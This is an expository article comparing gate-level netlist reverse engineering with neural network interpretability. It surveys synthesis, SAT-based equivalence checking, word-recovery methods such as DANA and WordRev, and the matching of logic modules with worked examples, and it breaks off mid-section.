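# Reverse engineering chip netlists and detecting hardware Trojans, as a precedent for neural network interpretability

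## What a chip netlist is and why it is compared with a neural network

A gate-level netlist is a list of the logic gates and storage elements in a digital chip and the wires that connect them. It is complete in the sense that anyone with enough patience can use it to work out what the chip will do with any input. But it omits almost everything the designers used to keep track of their work, such as signal names, the division into blocks and the comments in the code. Hardware reverse engineering tries to recover that information, and engineers have published methods for it since the 1980s. Researchers who study neural networks, the learned programs behind current AI systems, are in a position that looks similar, because they can read every number in the network but usually cannot say what any particular number is for.

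### Gates, flip-flops, words and modules

A logic gate takes a few bits as input and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Gates have no memory, so a chip stores bits in flip-flops. Each flip-flop holds one bit and updates it only at a tick of the clock, a signal that switches up and down at a steady rate. Between ticks the gates compute, and at the next tick the flip-flops store the results.

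Processor designers think in words rather than individual bits. A word is a group of bits treated as one value, such as a 32-bit number, and a row of flip-flops that holds a word is a register. Designers also think in modules, which are groups of gates that together perform one function. They nest modules inside one another, such as an adder inside an arithmetic unit inside a processor core, and this nesting is the design's hierarchy. Independently of this hierarchy, they distinguish the datapath, which stores and transforms words, from the control logic, which determines which operation happens when.

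### A small adder, from code to gates

Designers write all this as register-transfer level code, or RTL, which describes a circuit as operations on named multi-bit values. Synthesis is the automatic translation of RTL into optimised gates. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, a chapter from the documentation of the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, gives a minimal example in the hardware language Verilog: the line `y <= a + b`, tied to the clock tick. From this line, the tool builds an adder that computes a + b all the time and flip-flops that store the sum at each tick. The chip never runs the line as an instruction, as a computer would run a line of a program.

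Schoeberl (2026), in *Introduction to Chip Design Using Open-Source Tools*, takes a slightly larger adder from Verilog to a chip layout. The Verilog is about a dozen lines long. It stores two 8-bit inputs in registers named reg_a and reg_b, and their sum in a third register, reg_sum. The synthesis report lists 60 cells, which are ready-made gates and flip-flops from the chip factory's catalogue. Of these, 24 are flip-flops, as expected for three 8-bit registers, leaving 36 cells for the addition.

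Binary addition works as it does on paper, column by column with a carry. If a_i and b_i are the bits in column i, and c_i is the carry coming in, then the sum bit and the outgoing carry are

```
s_i     = a_i XOR b_i XOR c_i
c_(i+1) = (a_i AND b_i) OR (c_i AND (a_i XOR b_i))
```

A student would draw eight copies of this circuit, but a synthesis tool looks for a smaller design that behaves the same way. The first column has no incoming carry, and the last column's carry is discarded because reg_sum is only 8 bits wide, so the tool can drop gates at both ends. In between, it uses whichever cells work best. One cell in Schoeberl's report, which corresponds to no line of the source code, ANDs three bits, ORs the result with a fourth and inverts the output.

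The designers' information disappears in stages, and the order varies between tools. Comments go as soon as the tool reads the file. The tool then replaces the plus sign with a circuit that has the same function and breaks that circuit into single-bit gates. The sum is now eight separate wires, and only their labels show that they form one number, or which of them is worth 1 and which 128. Flattening removes the modules. In Yosys, the `flatten` command does this by replacing cells with their implementation, according to YosysHQ's *Working with hierarchy*. If the adder had been one module of a processor, its 60 cells would now be in one long list with all the processor's other cells, called a flat netlist. The tool can then merge gates across the old module boundaries, which may leave no clean boundary to find. Names go last. Many are still in the netlist file when the tool writes it, but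 the finished chip is silicon and metal without labels.

In *Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) assume that the analyst normally starts with the end product of this process, a flat netlist with no names, module hierarchy or record of the synthesis settings.

Much of the design still survives synthesis. A correct netlist computes the same function as the RTL. The clocking also remains visible because flip-flops are a distinct kind of cell, so an analyst can see at a glance where the circuit stores its state. Multi-bit words leave a repeated pattern, since adding two 8-bit numbers takes eight columns of similar gates. Trimming at the ends and irregular changes made by the optimiser in the middle make the pattern less regular, but it is usually still there.

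### How to prove what a circuit does

Suppose an analyst suspects that 36 unnamed gates add two 8-bit numbers. The 16 input bits have 65,536 possible combinations, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. Two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 combinations, about 18 billion billion, which is far too many to try. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis* gives simulating a sample of inputs as the usual check during design, but this leaves nearly all of the combinations untested.

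Equivalence checking means proving that two circuits give the same output for every input. The analyst feeds the same input bits to the unknown circuit and to a known adder, puts an XOR gate across each pair of corresponding outputs, and ORs the XORs together. The combined circuit outputs 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree on at least one output bit. The analyst then translates it into a logical formula and runs a SAT solver, a program that either finds inputs that make a formula true or proves that there are none. If the solver finds inputs that produce a 1, the unknown circuit fails to add them correctly. If it proves that there are none, the circuits agree on all 2^64 inputs, and nobody has had to test each one. A typical solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values responsible and never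 explores that combination again, which can rule out an enormous number of inputs at once.

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, lists SAT solving among several formal methods that researchers use to confirm a hypothesis about part of a netlist. Someone still has to supply the hypothesis and work out which wire carries which bit of which number. The solver also may not finish, because its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the formula, and some ordinary circuits, especially multipliers, are known to be hard for it.

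### Where netlists come from, and who wants them

The easiest way to get a netlist is to receive a file. A company that buys part of its design from a supplier may get the netlist directly, and a factory that makes a chip has the layout and can read the gates and wires from it.

Analysts can also recover a netlist from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring the user sets by loading a configuration file called the bitstream. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it from a separate memory chip, so an analyst can copy that memory or tap the connection. Manufacturers often encrypt bitstreams, but researchers have repeatedly broken the encryption. The file format is usually secret too, so analysts work it out by making tiny designs with the manufacturer's own software, changing one element at a time and watching which bits of the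 file change.

An analyst who has no file must start from the chip itself. The analyst dissolves the package with acid, strips the chip layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, stitches the pictures together and traces the wires. This destroys the chip, and a speck of dust can hide a connection. The process is also getting harder. Karadağ and colleagues found that published work mostly deals with manufacturing generations from 1999 to 2010, with only four papers on the kind of transistor introduced around 2012 and none on the newest. Imaging leaves errors in the netlist, but nearly all the algorithms for analysing netlists are designed for error-free ones. Success rates measured on clean test files therefore probably overstate how well the methods work on netlists recovered from photographs.

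Government agencies, defence contractors and specialised firms are the main groups that reverse engineer chips. They look for counterfeits, copied designs, security flaws and hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that usually lie inactive until a rare condition occurs. People who want to copy a design or plan where to put a Trojan can use the same skills. Unlike software reverse engineering, the field has no large hobbyist community, so public knowledge comes mostly from universities. The agencies may well have better capabilities that they keep private.

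Fyrbiak and colleagues hold that reverse engineering always succeeds with enough resources, and that the real question is how much time and money it takes, but they offer little argument for this. The public record is less encouraging about whole designs. Karadağ and colleagues describe the last steps, working out what the chip is for once its modules have been identified, as largely unexplored.

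### What is inside a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. In the basic case, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The output, called the neuron's activation, depends on the network's input, while the weights stay the same. In an ordinary network, a training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

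Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Reverse engineering has been part of its self-image from early on. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, the researcher Chris Olah coined it, and the first explicit definition, from 2021, likened the work to a programmer turning compiled binaries back into readable source code. (The field also says "circuit", by which it means a part of a network's computation that jointly produces some behaviour. There are no logic gates in it.)

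Researchers hope to find features, which are properties of the input or task that the network represents internally. In an image network, one feature might be the presence of a car. According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation should predict the presence of the concept, and changing the feature should change what the network does. A feature can correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a particular weighted mixture of many neurons.

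Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly so. A network could use these directions to represent features, with a little interference between them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with mixed responses can arise in other ways.

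### The comparison

In both cases, a person can read every component and still not know what the whole does. The trading firm Jane Street has set the public a puzzle of each kind. In 2026 it released the layout of a chip, down to every wire, and asked readers to find out what the chip did, warning them that "nothing is labeled". An earlier puzzle supplied a neural network with all its weights.

Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* recounts how a student named Alex solved a puzzle that asked for an input to which the network would not output 0, as it did for almost everything. Alex saw at once that the weights were all whole numbers and concluded that someone must have built the network by hand. He merged redundant neurons, which cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, and then turned it into a SAT problem. A SAT solver reduced this to 20,000 variables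 before it got stuck. Alex made progress when he noticed that the layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks. That suggested a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is hard to reverse, and a few test inputs pointed to MD5. But this network began as a logic design, so it is closer to a netlist than any trained network is, and the episode is a best case for the comparison.

The best-known related comparison is between neural networks and software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah matched the parts of a compiled program with those of a neural network. The first two columns below are Olah's pairings. The third column, which extends them to chips, is not Olah's.

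| Compiled program | Neural network | Gate-level netlist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Hardware reverse engineering |
| Program binary | Network parameters | The list of gates and wires |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture | The behaviour of each type of cell |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations | Bits on wires and in flip-flops |
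| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Word or single signal |

The third row fits chips least well, because a chip's wiring is its design, whereas a neural network's wiring comes largely from a standard architecture and its weights distinguish it from other networks.

Olah argues that nobody can understand a neural network by going through its possible inputs, because their number grows exponentially with input size. The same is true of ordinary programs, but people can understand those by reading the code, which is finite and vastly shorter than a list of everything the program can do. Similarly, the 32-bit adder has 2^64 possible inputs but a few hundred gates at most. A network's parameters are also a finite description, and people could use them to understand the network if they can learn to read them.

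According to Olah, an analyst reading them must first divide the program's memory into variables and then find out what each variable stands for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar approach for neural networks, in which researchers split the network into components and then look for the function of each. It also describes a second approach, which starts from a known concept and searches for the components that match it. Chip analysts use both approaches. They divide a netlist into groups of gates and try to determine what each group computes, or they search for a carry chain that indicates an adder.

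One large difference is that a netlist's missing names and modules once existed in a source file, so an analyst who recovers them can be right or wrong about them, whereas a trained network never had any. Olah does see a reason a network's activations might still be organized. Processors operate on bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related bits together, and functions that act on each neuron separately similarly encourage features to line up with neurons. Features often don't line up with neurons, though, and Olah regards that as a really tricky problem.

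Modularity, the division of a system into parts that interact through few, well-defined connections, makes a program easier to understand. But Olah thinks we can understand a program at all because its memory breaks down into variables with coherent meanings. The corresponding task in a netlist is to group thousands of unlabeled flip-flops into words.

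## Grouping single bits into words

Word recovery sorts the flip-flops of a flat netlist into groups, one for each register in the designer's source code. Each flip-flop goes into exactly one group, and a group is correct if it contains every bit of one register and nothing else. *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering* (Meade, Shamsi and colleagues, 2018) treats this as one level of netlist partitioning, which can also mean dividing a chip into modules or whole cores. Some methods also group ordinary wires, because a word can pass through a circuit without being stored in a register. Putting the bits of a word in order is a separate task.

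Analysts group bits into words early because most later steps depend on it. Equivalence checking, for example, can't start until the analyst knows which wires carry which number.

The netlist doesn't always determine the right grouping. *Leveraging FPGA Primitives to Improve Word Reconstruction during Netlist Reverse Engineering* gives the example of a processor's instruction register. One designer might declare it as a single word, while another might declare separate registers for the operation code and each argument. Both versions synthesise to the same netlist, so no algorithm can tell from the netlist which one the designer wrote.

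### Two 4-bit registers

Take a small piece of a design with two 4-bit registers, A and B:

```
if (load) begin
  A <= P + 1;
  B <= Q;
end
S <= A + B;
```

The analyst sees eight unlabelled flip-flops, f1 to f8, and does not know that f1 to f4 hold A and f5 to f8 hold B, lowest bit first. Suppose the analyst has already recovered the registers P, Q and S.

The first step groups flip-flops by their control signals. All eight flip-flops share the same clock, reset and enable signal (`load`). This step separates them from the rest of the chip but leaves A and B in one group of eight.

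Next, the analyst follows the wires to neighbouring registers. All eight flip-flops feed S, because the adder uses both words, so their successors don't distinguish them. But f1 to f4 take their data from P, and f5 to f8 take theirs from Q, so the analyst can use these predecessors to split the group into A and B.

This works only because P and Q are already groups. As single bits, f5 and f6 have no predecessor in common, since each copies a different flip-flop of Q. Most methods therefore run in rounds and use each recovered word, including any that are wrong, as evidence about its neighbours.

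Now suppose that P and Q load at the same time and their top bits store the same sign flag. A synthesis tool can detect that the two flip-flops always hold the same value, delete Q's copy and connect f8 to P's copy instead. The circuit behaves as before, but f8's predecessor is now in P, so the procedure returns a group of five and a group of three.

Researchers usually score such results with two numbers. Purity is the share of flip-flops that belong to the most common word in their group. Normalised mutual information (NMI), which Meade and colleagues proposed as a standard, compares the true grouping T with the proposed grouping G:

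```
NMI(T, G) = 2 I(T; G) / (H(T) + H(G))
```

H is the entropy of a grouping, which is larger when the flip-flops are split into more, smaller groups. I is the mutual information, which measures how much a flip-flop's proposed group reveals about its true word. The score is 1 when the proposed groups match the true words exactly.

| Grouping of the eight flip-flops | Purity | NMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
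| A and B, correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All eight together | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Every flip-flop alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Five and three, after the optimisation | 0.88 | 0.56 |

In the third row, leaving every bit in its own group gives perfect purity and an NMI of 0.50. This NMI rises as designs grow, reaching 0.73 for 100 registers of 32 bits each. A published NMI of 0.8 can therefore reflect much less success at grouping than it appears to.

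### What each cue assumes

Many methods compare the logic that feeds each flip-flop, on the assumption that designers apply the same operation to every bit of a word. This assumption fits ordinary arithmetic poorly, as register A shows. The lowest bit of P + 1 needs only an inverter and the next needs an XOR gate, while the top bit depends on all four bits of P. So f1 looks more like the plain copies in B than like f4. Optimisation adds further differences between the logic of each bit.

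Meade and colleagues built a method called REWIND on this cue. It picks an ungrouped signal at random, compares the tree of gates behind it with the tree behind every other ungrouped signal, and groups it with those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Their faster variant, REBUS, starts from known input words and compares only the signals that those words feed. As a baseline, they grouped flip-flops by control signals alone.

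Control-signal grouping assumes that designers load or clear a word as a whole, as most RTL does. It took less than a second on every design. It works badly when unrelated registers share the same control signals, and worst in a pipelined cipher where every register loads on every clock tick. Synthesis can also hide a shared signal. To meet timing limits, a tool may buffer each branch of an enable signal separately or duplicate the gates that compute it, so bits that share the signal receive it on different wires.

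The table gives average NMI for the four test designs: two cipher cores (AES and RSA) and two small processors (MSP430 and 8051). The ranges cover different search depths. The "alone" column is calculated from the flip-flop counts and entropies that Meade and colleagues list.

| Design | Flip-flops | Every flip-flop alone | Control signals | REWIND | REBUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES | 6,720 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.76 |
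| MSP430 | 734 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.41–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 |
| 8051 | 578 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.82 | 0.81–0.84 |
| RSA | 295 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.63–0.69 |

On three of the four designs, none of these averages is clearly better than leaving every flip-flop ungrouped. Some settings did better, but an analyst with an unknown chip cannot tell which ones they are. REWIND was also slow, taking 146 seconds on AES at a depth of two gates and 4,578 seconds at a depth of five, while REBUS took 20 seconds or less.

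Grouping by shared neighbours assumes that the bits of a word come from the same registers and go to the same registers. A designer who packs unrelated status flags into one register breaks this assumption even before synthesis.

Placement software, more than the designer, determines which cells sit close together. It puts connected cells near each other to keep wires short, so the bits of a register often end up side by side. This effect should be weaker on an FPGA, where flip-flop positions are fixed in advance and the software may have to spread a register out.

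*Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) grouped FPGA cells that were close together and had similar surrounding circuitry. Across 13 designs of 153 to 3,607 cells, the average NMI was 0.73. In one comparison, leaving distance out of the main grouping step cut NMI from 0.74 to 0.63, so location does help identify words. For another design, NMI stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 when the synthesis settings changed.

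Their more detailed counts are less encouraging. For a circuit that computes a discrete cosine transform, NMI was 0.76, but the method joined only about 6% of the pairs of cells that belonged together. The reported accuracy for that circuit was still 0.99, because accuracy also counts pairs correctly kept apart, and nearly all pairs in a large design belong apart. The distance and similarity limits were also the ones that scored best on the same designs.

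### WordRev: following a known word

*WordRev* (Li, Gascon and colleagues, 2013) comb ​ines a comparison of input logic with a way of using one known word to find the next. It first looks for pieces of circuit with the same shape, which takes little computation and finds bits that might belong together. It then compares what those pieces compute. For each gate, it lists "cuts", small sets of wires whose values determine the gate's output, and checks whether different gates compute the same function of their cuts. Two bits can therefore match even if synthesis built them from different gates.

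The propagation step then starts from words that the analyst already has. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013), in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, who took this step over from WordRev, explain it with a circuit that selects between two 3-bit words, u and v, and inverts the result:

```
w_i = NOT u_i   if c = 0
w_i = NOT v_i   if c = 1        (i = 1, 2, 3)
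```

Suppose only u is known. The program works by guessing and checking:

1. It collects the outputs of gates that are of the same type and receive u's bits on the same input pin. These outputs are a candidate word, here w.
2. It finds nearby wires that influence every bit of the candidate. These are possible control wires, here c.
3. It sets every bit of u to a symbol D, which stands for "0 or 1, whichever it is", and marks the other inputs, including v, as unknown.
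4. It tries the possible values of the control wires, up to three wires at a time, and calculates the outputs. An AND gate with inputs D and 1 gives D, for example, and one with inputs D and 0 gives 0.
5. It accepts the candidate if every bit comes out as D or NOT D.

With c = 0, all three bits of w are NOT D, so u reaches w intact and w is a word. With c = 1, the bits are unknown. The program can also run the check backwards from w, which identifies v as another word. The search then continues from v and w.

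Propagation relies on designers moving words around whole. It passes through logic that copies, inverts or selects a word, but an adder normally stops it because each output bit also depends on bits of another number. Propagation must start from words already identified, which Subramanyan and colleagues got from rows of matching one-bit circuits, such as the columns of an adder. Their tools usually couldn't determine the order of the bits in a register, but could sometimes get it by propagating an ordered word from an adder.

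Li and colleagues tested WordRev on several open-source designs and on a system-on-chip (a processor and its supporting circuits on one piece of silicon) with about 400,000 cells. According to McKendrick and colleagues, Li and colleagues published running times but no measure of accuracy, and never released the program. Meade and colleagues add that, under one synthesis setting, WordRev propagated only 4 bits of the 6-bit words, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that optimisation could disrupt it.

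The closest evidence of its speed comes from the larger tool set of Subramanyan and colleagues, which also identifies the operations between words. That tool set took at most a little over three minutes on each of eight designs, and slightly over two hours on a system-on-chip with 375,090 gates and similar elements. They had first simplified that chip by removing buffers, delays and pairs of inverters that cancelled out, which cut the count by 55%.

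### DANA: ignoring the gates

Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, instead discarded the logic. DANA replaces everything between two flip-flops with a single arrow, which shows that data can flow from one to the other but not what happens to it on the way. They also tried grouping by the shape of the logic, but this made results worse on virtually every design.

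DANA groups flip-flops only if they have the same clock and control signals and lie at the same stage of the data flow. Before checking this, it merges duplicated gates, so that an enable signal copied during synthesis counts as one signal.

DANA then begins with every flip-flop in its own group and applies nine operations. Some merge groups with the same predecessors or successors, or with similar numbers of them. One merges groups with the same control signals, and others split a group whose members have different neighbours. DANA tries every sequence of two operations and counts how many of the resulting groupings contain each group. Among the groups with close to the highest count, it picks the one that would leave the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight, then repeats this for the remaining flip-flops. The next round starts from the grouping this produces, and the process repeats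 until nothing changes.

An analyst who knows from a datasheet that a chip is, say, a 32-bit processor can tell DANA to prefer groups of that size. Without such a hint, DANA prefers groups of eight or more, which counts against small registers like A and B above. Albartus and colleagues justify this preference by arguing that data mostly moves through wide registers and that narrow ones tend to be control logic.

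They tested nine open-source designs, each synthesised once for an ordinary chip and once for an FPGA. These are the results for ordinary chips, on a server processor:

| Design | Flip-flops | NMI / purity | Time | NMI / purity with size hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES (cipher) | 6,720 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 10.6 s | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| DES (cipher) | 1,976 | 0.84 / 0.48 | 0.7 s | 0.98 / 0.98 |
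| PRESENT (cipher) | 151 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.1 s | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| RSA (cipher) | 8,715 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 73.5 s | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2,245 | 0.67 / 0.99 | 4.4 s | 0.92 / 0.99 |
| edge (32-bit processor) | 2,929 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 3.8 s | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| ibex (32-bit processor) | 2,354 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 20.7 s | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| open8 (8-bit processor) | 208 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.2 s | 0.95 / 0.94 |
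| OpenTitan (system-on-chip) | 22,134 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 156.2 s | 0.89 / 0.91 |

Albartus and colleagues describe this as almost perfect recovery, which is fair for the processors. For OpenTitan, putting every flip-flop in its own group would score about 0.79 if all its registers were 32 bits wide, so 0.90 is a real gain but a smaller one than it looks.

Some low scores also understate the quality of DANA's output. In each round of the DES cipher, DANA merged a 56-bit key register with two 32-bit halves of the data. Such a group can have a purity of at most 56/120, or 0.47, but the output still clearly showed all 16 rounds, and size hints separated the three registers. In SHA-3, DANA cut one long register into pieces of about 32 bits. It scored 0.67 on this version and 0.94 on the FPGA version of the same design, so the choice of synthesis tool and target alone made a large difference.

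Even an imperfect grouping can save an analyst a lot of work. In OpenTitan's processor, the program counter, which stores the address of the current instruction, has 31 bits that change. When Albartus and colleagues told DANA to prefer registers of that width, they had 17 candidates to check instead of roughly 22,000 flip-flops. DANA is now a plugin for HAL, an open-source netlist analysis program (Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2025, *HAL*).

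### Adders and memories on FPGAs

McKendrick and colleagues found that DANA did less well on larger and more varied FPGA designs. On a standard set of FPGA benchmarks, its average NMI was 0.80 and its average purity 0.64, with purity as low as 0.13 on one design.

Their remedy uses the ready-made adders, multipliers and memories that FPGAs contain and ordinary chips lack. Synthesis tools use these blocks where they can, and the blocks have multi-bit ports, so word boundaries survive in the hardware. If the four outputs of a 4-bit adder block run straight into four flip-flops, those flip-flops almost certainly belong to one word. If there is logic in between, the program ignores the connection. It joins chained adder blocks into one wide adder, then uses the resulting groups to start a search much like DANA's.

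This raised average NMI to 0.92, average purity to 0.82, and the lowest purity from 0.13 to 0.58. No design took more than ten minutes. The two designs with the fewest special blocks per register did not improve. The cue depends on the design including arithmetic and on the synthesis tool having used the special blocks for it.

Narayanan, Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues, in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, also use the FPGA's carry chains, the dedicated wiring that passes carries along an adder, to find words. Their full toolset, which also identifies operations and sequential modules, accounted for 34% to 100% of the gates in real designs. Like coverage figures in much of this field, that range counts every gate the tools assigned to something, whether or not the assignment was correct.

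### Learned methods

ReBERT, a method from the University of Wisconsin–Madison that was due to appear at a 2025 conference, replaces hand-written similarity rules with a language model. According to the group's announcement, WISCAD's *Best Paper Candidate* (2024), ReBERT turns a circuit into a sequence of tokens and adds a code for each gate's position in the circuit's tree. The model, a version of BERT, then infers which bits form words. Karadağ and colleagues class this with the methods that compare input logic. A trained model may recognise resemblances that a fixed rule would miss, but it still relies on the bits of a word resembling each other after synthesis.

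LOCA, the system in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), uses large language models to recover RTL from a netlist, but it first groups flip-flops by structural analysis, as older methods do. It separates flip-flops that have different enable signals, input and output connections, or dependencies on other groups, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. An AI agent then receives a group, along with all the logic that determines its next value, and rewrites it as RTL. LOCA splits groups of more than 600 gates into smaller pieces for the agents, and tries to keep related columns, such as those of an adder, in the same piece.

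The grouping thus decides what each agent sees, so an agent that receives only three bits of a 4-bit counter has to explain a circuit that nobody designed. Even after a perfect grouping, most of the work remains. *RTLREX* (2026), another system for recovering RTL, points out that words show which values a circuit operates on, but not what it does to them.

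## Identifying what a block of gates computes

An analyst might learn from word recovery that two 8-bit words enter a block of gates and a third comes out. To learn what the block computes, the analyst compares it with circuits whose function is already known, such as adders. The analyst can look for the same kinds of gates wired in the same pattern, which is called structural matching, or for the same outputs from the same inputs, which is called functional matching. Functional matching can identify an adder even if its gates are wired differently from those in the known circuit.

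The two can disagree even about a tiny circuit. A synthesis tool can build x XOR y from a single XOR cell or from four NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1:

```
n = x NAND y
z = (x NAND n) NAND (y NAND n)
```

The two versions look nothing alike, but they give the same output for all four input combinations. Replacing the first NAND with a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0, makes z always 0, even though the wiring and the other three gates stay the same.

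Functional matching requires exact equality, so a small imaging error can defeat it. If the error removes one gate or wire from the analyst's copy of an adder, the copy no longer adds and the comparison fails, though a structural score would drop only slightly. According to Karadağ and colleagues, early structural work searched for exact copies of a known graph inside a larger one, but this took so much computation that later researchers turned to approximate measures of similarity. Xu, Daudt Franck and Pagliarini (2026), in *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques*, describe the field's move from manual and structural analysis to graph theory and machine learning.

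### Matching small pieces of logic

The tool set of Subramanyan and colleagues starts with bit slices, small one-output functions that a circuit repeats for each bit of a word. Like WordRev, the program finds them by listing each gate's cuts, the sets of wires that determine its output. The carry logic of one adder column, for example, has four gates:

```
g1 = a AND b
g2 = a XOR b
g3 = c AND g2
g4 = g1 OR g3
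```

The program works forward from the inputs. The cuts of g1 are {g1} and {a, b}, and those of g3 are {g3}, {c, g2} and {a, b, c}. Combining a cut of g1 with a cut of g3 gives a cut of g4, such as {g1, g3}, {g1, c, g2} or {a, b, c}. The program then works out g4 as a function of each cut. For {a, b, c}, the outputs are 00010111 as the inputs run from 000 to 111, so g4 is 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1. This is the standard carry function. The program would find the carry function in any other arrangement of gates too, as long as the optimiser left a, b and c as wires.

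Subramanyan and colleagues limited cuts to six inputs, which gave an average of 15 to 35 cuts per gate. The number rises steeply if more inputs are allowed. They consider the limit mild, since most common bit slices need fewer than six inputs.

The next step is to look each function up in a library, and here the missing names cause trouble. The analyst doesn't know which wire is a and which is c, so ab + c and bc + a have to count as the same function. Polarity may be unknown as well, because a synthesis tool is free to carry a signal in inverted form. A function of n inputs has n! possible orders, 2^n choices of which inputs to invert, and 2 choices for the output:

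| Inputs | Variants (n! × 2^n × 2) |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 96 |
| 4 | 768 |
| 6 | 92,160 |
| 8 | 20,643,840 |
| 10 | 7,431,782,400 |

These are upper limits, and symmetry often reduces them. The carry function treats its three inputs alike, so only 8 of its 96 variants are different. Still, the largest of the eight ordinary test designs has 14,291 gates. With 15 to 35 cuts per gate, there are several hundred thousand functions to look up, and trying up to 92,160 variants of each would take tens of billions of comparisons.

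Programs avoid most of this by converting each function to a standard form that all its variants share, so that one comparison shows whether two functions match. Counting the 1s in the output column can also rule out some matches quickly. Reordering the inputs never changes that count, so two functions with different counts can't be reorderings of each other. Subramanyan and colleagues simplified the problem further in the bit-slice step by allowing only for unknown input order, which leaves at most 720 variants. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues allowed for both order and polarity when they compared whole modules with a library in an earlier version of the tool set, described in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*.

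### Assembling modules

A single matching slice is weak evidence of a module, since any design contains many stray gates that happen to compute a carry. The program therefore searches for matching slices connected in a pattern typical of a module. In a multiplexer, which selects one of two words, the slices share a select wire. In an adder, the output of each carry slice feeds the next. In RISC FPU, the largest of the ordinary designs, these two patterns yielded 140 multiplexers and 37 adders or subtractors, among other modules.

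Some modules, such as decoders, have no repeated slice. A decoder takes a binary number and switches on the one output wire that corresponds to it, so each output has different logic. But all the outputs depend on the same inputs, unlike those of an adder, whose lowest sum bit depends only on the lowest bits of the two numbers. The program groups signals that depend on the same inputs, then checks that each can be 1 and that no two can be 1 together. The pair "x AND y" and "x AND NOT y" passes this loose test even if the designer didn't intend it as a decoder.

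Counters, shift registers and memories contain flip-flops, and the program finds them by first looking for a pattern of connections and then checking the logic. In a counter that counts upwards, a bit flips when all the lower bits are 1. Each flip-flop therefore receives signals from itself and every lower bit, and from no higher bit. When the program finds a group wired like this, it fixes the current values of the bits and simplifies the logic that sets the next value. If the group is a counter, this is what should be left:

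| Lower bits | This bit now | Condition for the next value to be 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1 | 0 | (enable AND NOT reset) OR set |
| All 1 | 1 | (NOT enable AND NOT reset) OR set |
| At least one 0 | 1 | NOT reset OR set |

A SAT solver checks only that each row gives the same function for every bit in the group, so the analyst doesn't need to know the enable, reset and set conditions. A mismatch rules the group out, but a match is strong evidence and not quite a proof, because the check omits the case in which a bit and at least one lower bit are both 0.

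A shift register is a chain in which each flip-flop has exactly one path to the next, and a solver checks that all of them shift under the same condition. To find a small memory, the program looks for trees of gates with flip-flops at the leaves. It checks that each address passes exactly one stored bit to the output and that every bit has an address. It also checks that the write logic can write to every row, but never to two rows at once. In RISC FPU, this method found a register file of 32 words of 32 bits, with two read ports and one write port.

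Because these searches run separately, their results often include the same gates. In the microcontroller oc8051, the logic that reads the memory is made of multiplexers, so two searches find it. The tools initially reported 5,447 decoders and 835 multiplexers in this design, which has only 8,164 gates. Subramanyan and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose modules that don't overlap and that together cover as many gates as possible. The program can also trim a module. If two slices of a 5-bit multiplexer belong to a memory, it keeps the memory and a 3-bit multiplexer. After this step, 48 decoders and 141 multiplexers remained in the results for oc8051.

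### Proving that a block adds

Bit slices work for circuits with a repeating pattern. For other circuits, Subramanyan and colleagues extracted all the gates between two known input words and a known output word, then compared them with reference circuits for addition, subtraction, shifting and other common operations.

An ordinary equivalence check is often too strict for this. Suppose a control wire m makes the block add when m = 0 and subtract when m = 1. The block as a whole is then equivalent to neither an adder nor a subtractor. If X stands for the data inputs, Y for the control inputs, C for the unknown block and R for the reference circuit, the useful question is

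```
Is there a Y such that, for every X,  C(X, Y) = R(X)?
```

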